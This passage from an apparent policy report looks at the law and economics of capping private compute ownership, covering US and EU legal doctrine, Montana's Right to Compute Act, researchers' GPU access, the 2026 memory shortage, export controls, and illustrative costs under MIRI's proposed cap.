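Gun owners have a right that computer owners lack, because the Second Amendment protects the right to "keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on handguns in the home. The Court used eighteenth-century dictionaries to define arms as weapons and armour that a person can carry. Newer weapons can also be protected. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Court rejected a ruling that had denied stun guns protection partly because they didn't exist in 1791.

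No court has extended the Second Amendment to ordinary computers. The best argument for doing so is that the US government classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996, but that classification was for export licensing, and people don't carry servers for self-defense. Even if a court accepted the argument, it might not help hobbyists, because *Heller* allows bans on "dangerous and unusual" weapons, and a government that wants to cap compute already believes that large clusters can be extremely dangerous.

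Since *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), gun laws have had to fit the country's historical tradition of regulating guns, and many have failed that test. The Duke Center for Firearms Law reports that the justices scheduled argument on assault weapon bans for 2 December 2026 and plan to discuss two challenges to the National Firearms Act's registration rules on 11 December. Wins for gun owners on Second Amendment grounds would not help computer owners. Congress could probably ban private ownership of a large AI cluster, even though it can't ban handguns, which kill thousands of Americans a year.

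### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some state legislators want to give computer owners protection that the federal Constitution doesn't provide. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to pass such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

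Montana's test is close to strict scrutiny. The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: risk policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and control of nuisances from data centres. "Computational resources" means any tool that helps with any form of computation, digital or analogue, so the term includes slide rules.

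If a Montana county adopted the 16-chip licence, the hobbyist would have a strong case. The county would have to prove that the limit was necessary, and would struggle to explain why a rule about harmful uses wasn't enough. The county's best reply is that the clause applies only to a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could therefore require the hobbyist to prove such an infringement first, which the federal cases show is difficult. The Act also doesn't mention damages or create a specific right to sue.

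Montana's Right to Compute Act gives no protection against Congress. The Act disclaims any effect on federal law, which would override it anyway under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, so Montanans would still need any licence that federal law required. The Act gives only weak protection against the state legislature, which can repeal it or add exceptions because it is an ordinary statute. The legislators who passed it declared that the state constitution already contains a right to compute, but only the courts can decide whether it does.

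The Act also doesn't restrain manufacturers. It covers government actions, which it defines as rules made by state or local bodies, so a console maker can still lock its machines, and Nvidia can still make customers run software that reports a chip's location. The Act also preserves copyright law, including the federal rules against breaking digital locks. Computer owners are far more likely to face restrictions from a manufacturer than from a county.

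### Bills in other states

The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) for state legislators to copy, uses almost the same words as Montana's law. It leaves out Montana's requirement of a risk policy for AI in critical infrastructure, and suggests placing the law next to the state's rules on takings of private property.

New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. A House committee voted 15 to 0 for House Bill 1124, and the full House passed it on 11 March 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Senate sent it to "interim study" on 14 May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law. The House killed an earlier proposal, CACR 6, which would have put the right into the state constitution, where a later legislature couldn't simply have repealed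 it.

Ohio's House Bill 392 had received four committee hearings by March 2026, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026). The Ohio Legislature still listed the bill in its first committee at that time, and the bill will lapse at the end of December unless both chambers pass it. South Carolina's House Bill 4657, from January 2026, had only reached a committee by that spring. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, wants Michigan to pass a similar law. It describes Montana's Act as requiring a way to shut down AI systems, but Montana's legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

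### Whom these laws protect

Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a group that campaigns for lighter technology rules, say the government should have to justify a restriction before people lose access to computing. They imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. They think legislators should punish fraud or sabotage rather than restrict the machine, and that an explicit right would stop regulators from gradually adding permit requirements. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* adds that states enacted more than 100 laws on AI and related technologies in 2025, and warns that many of them will help foreign rivals.

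MIRI's draft would limit some home servers, but it would do so through a treaty and federal law, which no state statute can block. The state measure that Barkley and Chinault cite is California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. They acknowledge that its computing thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers, though they feared that later bills would set lower thresholds.

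Critics argue that right-to-compute laws mainly protect large companies, and the rules states are considering support this argument. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) says the model bill would limit restrictions on cloud computing and data-centre infrastructure. New York's legislature has passed a moratorium on data-centre growth, and the ACLU's *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills* urged the governor to sign it. In Ohio, the witnesses against the right-to-compute bill talked about data centres' water use. Ohio legislators were also considering a separate bill to halve a tax break for future data centres, set standards for their water use and make them pay for their grid connections, according to GovTech's *Ohio Lawmakers Set to Vote on State’s First Data Center Rules* (2026).

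A data-centre company with a legal department could use a right-to-compute law to fight a moratorium. An individual would have fewer occasions to use one, because hardly any county limits home computers. But the critique goes a little too far. Montana's Act expressly lets governments deal with nuisances from data centres, so noise and water rules have a good chance of surviving. The Act also protects a gaming PC on the same terms as a server hall, so residents would benefit if a town restricted home servers or cryptocurrency mining. For now, most of the benefit goes to the companies that states are trying to regulate.

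### The same licence in the European Union

European judges would apply the same test to most of these disputes. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, privacy, personal data, expression and the freedom to conduct a business. A law may limit any of these rights if it serves a genuine public interest and is proportionate, meaning it's suitable for its purpose, goes no further than necessary and doesn't destroy the core of the right.

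Business owners seldom win on that test. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster let rivals show short clips of its football matches for no more than the cost of providing access. The Charter requires fair compensation when the state deprives someone of property, but it lets the state regulate how people use it. The Czech Republic challenged stricter EU limits on semi-automatic guns and lost in 2019, partly because governments could let existing owners keep theirs. An EU compute licence that treated current owners the same way would probably survive.

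The cloud company would have a better chance in Europe than in the United States. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of everybody's communications for at least six months. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. American courts give such records little protection once a customer has handed them to a company. An EU law that made cloud companies log every customer's computing would face a serious challenge, but one that covered only very large training runs would be much easier to defend.

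## What researchers, small firms and individuals would lose

A judge deciding whether a compute law goes further than necessary needs to know how much people would lose under it. No country has capped how much computing power its residents may own, so nobody has measured the losses directly. The best evidence comes from shortages and export controls, which have already made computing scarcer for some people, and from surveys of how much computing power researchers have now.

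### Four GPUs at a time

Most academic AI research runs on very little hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a turn on shared machines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090 gaming cards.

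That survey was small, and it spread by word of mouth and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints. But a much larger study found the same number. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose AI models and surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Newer figures are scarce, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey in November 2026.

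Universities also run shared clusters. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a typical campus as having a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Australian institutions average 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Smaller institutions often have no cluster. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have one, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) found that American university systems are growing by about 18% a year, compared with 78% for industry.

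The extent of the harm to research is less clear. Hao and colleagues found that a paper's citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more strongly with total arithmetic speed. Even the stronger correlation may partly reflect reputation, since rich institutions also employ well-known researchers. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed American AI researchers for *Resource Democratization* and found that most worried more about talent and data than about computing power. The exceptions were researchers who already used a lot of computing power.

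A limit on hardware would affect researchers unevenly. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed were about training models from scratch, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Researchers who study how models learn might have to change subject, but those who test or adjust finished models could lose a few GPUs and carry on.

### Public computing programmes

Governments lend computers to researchers who can't afford their own. The American programme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other donations from companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). For example, doctoral students at the University of Utah used a public machine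 to test how reliable compressed language models are (NSF, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*).

NAIRR is tiny compared with the big AI companies. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its capacity at roughly 5,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 340 times as much at the end of 2025. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to make the programme permanent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate they spend $35 million every 25 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, since the award pays for coordination and support while others supply the machines, and the companies' total includes things other than AI.

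Time on public machines also goes mostly to institutions that are already strong. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the leading research universities made up 71% of the users of America's shared national systems from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. If a law pushed more people onto these systems, a small college with nobody to write applications for computing time would be at a disadvantage.

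The European Union's programme, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and is free for researchers. China is linking its data centres and supercomputers into a national network that researchers can pay to use, much as they pay for electricity.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres need so much memory that manufacturers have less to sell to everyone else. The shortage has shown how a sudden rise in the price of computing affects small buyers.

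Hobbyists were the first to notice the rise in memory prices. Geerling (2025) reports in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* that a 64-gigabyte kit of PC memory bought for $209 earlier in the year cost $650 by December. By August 2026, Dell was asking $9,958.78 for one 64-gigabyte server module, according to the reseller PC Server and Parts (2026). That is about what five RTX 5090 graphics cards cost at launch, though large customers seldom pay list prices.

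Laboratories have had the same trouble. In a mid-2026 letter, *Important Information About ICER's Next Cluster Acquisition*, Michigan State University's computing institute told researchers that CPU prices had risen four- to fivefold in a year and GPU prices two- to threefold. It warned that the next cluster would be smaller and that researchers who didn't help pay for it shouldn't expect much more capacity. University budget cuts, as well as the shortage, were to blame.

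Computers have become harder to buy as well as more expensive. University of Illinois' *IT Server and RAM Shortage* warns departments that some quotes last only three days and that manufacturers have cancelled resellers' orders and made them reorder at a higher price. UC Riverside's *Computer Purchasing Reminder* (2026) gives a wait of 6 to 14 weeks and says the university might have to pay any price increase that takes effect before delivery. A professor with a fixed grant can't easily plan for these delays and price increases.

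If prices double or triple, the effect on a buyer is like that of a 100% to 200% duty. The price rise is worse in one respect, because a tariff leaves the goods on sale and raises money that the government could spend on public computing.

The shortage has also affected people who buy ordinary PCs and phones. PC shipments fell 20% in twelve months, according to Hale's *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (2026). The market researcher IDC expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% to $586 in 2026 and to reach $682 in 2027, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). It also expects manufacturers to sell 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Many people in poorer countries have no computer other than a phone of that kind.

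Those averages overstate the price rise for any particular phone, because the average also goes up when cheap models disappear. IDC assumes that each major manufacturer will raise its own prices by 10% to 30%. Its forecasts have been unreliable. In February 2026, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected phone shipments to recover by 2% in 2027, but by December the firm expected them to fall by 12.6%.

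The memory shortage is pushing some researchers to develop algorithms that need less memory, according to the journal Nature, quoted in The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry*. Such algorithms reduce the researchers' losses, but they would also make a legal limit on memory easier to get around.

### Chinese users under export controls

Chinese users are the largest group to have lived under legal limits on processors, and the gamers among them lost little. After the United States restricted the RTX 4090 in October 2023, some Chinese shops more than doubled their asking prices. A few months later Nvidia released the slightly slower 4090D at 12,999 yuan, the original's launch price. Most games ran around 5% slower on it. In August 2025 Nvidia cut the memory of its top Chinese gaming card from 32 gigabytes to 24, again keeping the price the same. The smaller memory makes little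 difference in most games but limits which AI models an owner can run.

AI companies found substitutes as well. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made for China, using about a tenth of the chip time Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Few university laboratories have engineers like DeepSeek's, so its success is weak evidence of how they coped.

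Chinese buyers hoarded H20 chips, and Nagar and Eaves infer that export controls caused shortages of the best chips for running finished models. Such shortages would also affect researchers. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because buyers might also hoard chips if they expect a ban.

There seems to be no good study of how the controls affected Chinese research output. One would be hard to do because the first controls came less than two months before ChatGPT, and AI research then boomed everywhere. By Hao and colleagues' count, papers on large general-purpose models rose from 2% of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024, and the United States and China generally produced the most. Chinese researchers kept publishing, but nobody knows how much more they would have published with better chips.

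### Four users under the proposed rules

The four Americans in this table are invented, and the costs that follow are illustrative. The table compares their hardware with MIRI's proposed cap of 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The last column shows how long each person's hardware, running at half its peak speed, would take to do 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty would require approval for a training run.

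| User | Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Time to 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 1 RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 32 | 276 days |
| Hobbyist | 8 used V100s | 1.01 | 256 | 231 days |
| Ten-person startup | 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 | 7 days |
| University cluster | 64 H100s | 64 | 5,120 | 44 hours |

The student's hardware is far below every limit. Officials have considered a 25% tariff on gaming cards, which could raise the price of a $1,999 card by up to $500. An exemption for research might not help, because the importer has to claim it, and a distributor bringing in a thousand cards doesn't know which will go to students. An exemption for all consumer electronics helps the student much more, because the importer doesn't need to know who the buyer is.

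Plan A might eventually replace gaming cards with versions that can't train AI, and the student would then have to rent a processor. If the student trains models for 2,000 hours a year on the RTX 5090, the same work would take about 850 hours on an H100. At $2.50 an hour, that comes to about $2,100 a year, more than the card cost. The treaty's ban on research into cheaper training could do more damage. If the student's thesis is on that subject, an exemption for small computers would not make the research legal.

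The treaty would affect the university most. It would have to move its 64 chips, worth $1.92 million, to a monitored site. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips need 96 kilowatts, and if space costs $200 a month per kilowatt, housing them would cost about $230,000 a year. The university would save some money on its own building, but it would also need someone to deal with inspectors, at perhaps half a salary, or $60,000.

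Delay could matter more to its researchers than money. A run using the whole cluster reaches the level that requires approval in under two days. If approval took a month, the researchers would wait about 16 times as long as the run lasted.

Most academic projects would stay under the limit of 10^22 operations, which four H100s would take a month to reach. But some academics work close to it. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that eight H100s could reproduce Pythia-6.9B, an open model that researchers use to study how language models learn, in 32 days. That takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, so a university would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to repeat an experiment published in 2023. The current tariff burdens universities much less, because its research exemption would save them $75,000 on each H200 server.

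The startup owns two H200 servers. Their arithmetic speed is exactly at the treaty's limit, which is allowed, but their memory is well over the memory limit. The company could sell one server or move both to a monitored site for about $58,000 a year, on the same assumptions. Any customers with confidential data would want to know what the inspectors could see. The tariff's exemption for startups would have saved this one $150,000 when it bought the servers.

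Plan A would require the startup to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling its chips. If permission takes three months and computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a server that would have sold for $300,000 loses about $26,000 of its value during the wait. If the paperwork takes one employee four weeks a year, it would use nearly 1% of the startup's working time, but a negligible share for a firm with 10,000 employees.

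A hobbyist has found a retired server with eight of Nvidia's old V100 chips for $6,000. A proposed treaty would have governments try to monitor sales of computing power above one H100-equivalent. The server is just over that limit, but the dealer could bring it under by removing one card and selling it separately. A register of AI chips that cost as much per item as Canada's gun register would add about $800, or 13%, to the server's price. Using the thresholds in American export rules would help the hobbyist, because a V100 scores too low to count as a restricted chip.

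The hobbyist's bigger problem is likely to be supply. Cloud companies sell servers they no longer want, and dealers resell some to individuals. If each resale needed permission, or if governments paid owners to hand in chips, as MIRI suggests, many of those servers would never reach the second-hand market, even if small buyers were exempt from the rules.

### Renting and owning

Supporters of a cap can answer that people would lose much less than these examples imply, because they could rent processors. Even without a cap, somebody who needs 64 H100s for a week does better to rent them, because renters get newer chips and don't have to install or repair anything.

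For steady use, owning a machine has been much cheaper than renting one. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at under $200,000 in 2024. Reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Electricity and staff add to the cost of owning, but a laboratory that keeps its machine busy more than about half the time would probably still save money. The shortage has since changed both prices.

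American grant rules also often favour buying computers over renting them. Universities add an overhead charge to most research spending, but usually not to equipment. With an overhead rate of 50%, $10,000 of cloud time can cost a grant $15,000, while a $10,000 computer costs $10,000. For this reason, Michigan State University's Institute for Cyber-Enabled Research now lets researchers buy a fraction of a server as equipment.

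Renting doesn't protect anybody from a shortage either. Cloud companies pass on their higher costs through prices, usage caps or slower service, as an engineer explains in TechTarget's *Is the AI memory shortage stifling enterprise adoption?*

Renting a computer instead of owning one also brings some losses that can't be measured in money. Customers give up some privacy even if they encrypt their data, because the provider knows who they are and may have to tell the government. A rented machine is useless without a connection, so it won't work on a research ship that is offline or in a hospital that keeps patient records off the internet. The provider can also close a customer's account, which would not stop a computer the customer owns from working.

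How much freedom customers give up by renting depends on what they rent. A rented GPU can run an open model that the customer has altered, so it suits most of the 57% of academics in the 2024 survey who used GPUs to analyse models. A company that sells only answers from its own model doesn't let customers look inside it. Neither arrangement suits researchers who want to change a chip's firmware or look for security flaws in it, because they need a machine they are allowed to break.

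### Would limits on the largest buyers help small ones?

The memory shortage is also an argument for limits. If AI companies' purchases have made computers expensive for everyone else, restricting those purchases might make them cheaper. Multi-year contracts and AI orders take up about half of memory makers' available capacity. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* explains that suppliers prioritise large technology firms, which leaves less memory for phones, laptops and cars. In June 2026 American trade groups for carmakers, retailers, medical device makers and others asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

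Stockpiling accounts for some of the demand. In *How hardware manufacturers can overcome the storage supply squeeze*, Rogers describes companies buying parts for data centres that nobody has built yet. Rogers runs a British server maker that competes with them for memory, and says it too now buys ten times as much in advance as it ever did. A limit on hoarding could release some supply quickly without reducing the amount of computing anyone does.

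After cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2022, many miners stopped buying graphics cards and sold the ones they had, and by that summer gamers could again buy new cards at about list price. Miners had been buying the same cards as gamers, but AI companies mostly buy specialised chips and memory. If AI companies bought less, manufacturers would have to switch production back to ordinary parts before gamers or laboratories benefited.

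IDC's analysts doubt that PC sales would rebound even if demand for AI cooled, and they expect memory to stay scarce until at least the second half of 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). Manufacturers might respond to a legal limit by building fewer factories, which would keep prices high for longer.

Whether a limit leaves more chips for small buyers also depends on its details. MIRI's cap applies only to unmonitored chips, so by itself it would free very few. The treaty's limits on training would probably free more, because companies would have less reason to buy chips. Export controls haven't obviously helped small buyers. Nvidia says other customers are waiting for the chips it can't sell to China, and the biggest of them can pay the most. The American tariff of January 2026 favours large buyers, because its data-centre exemption covers only very large sites.
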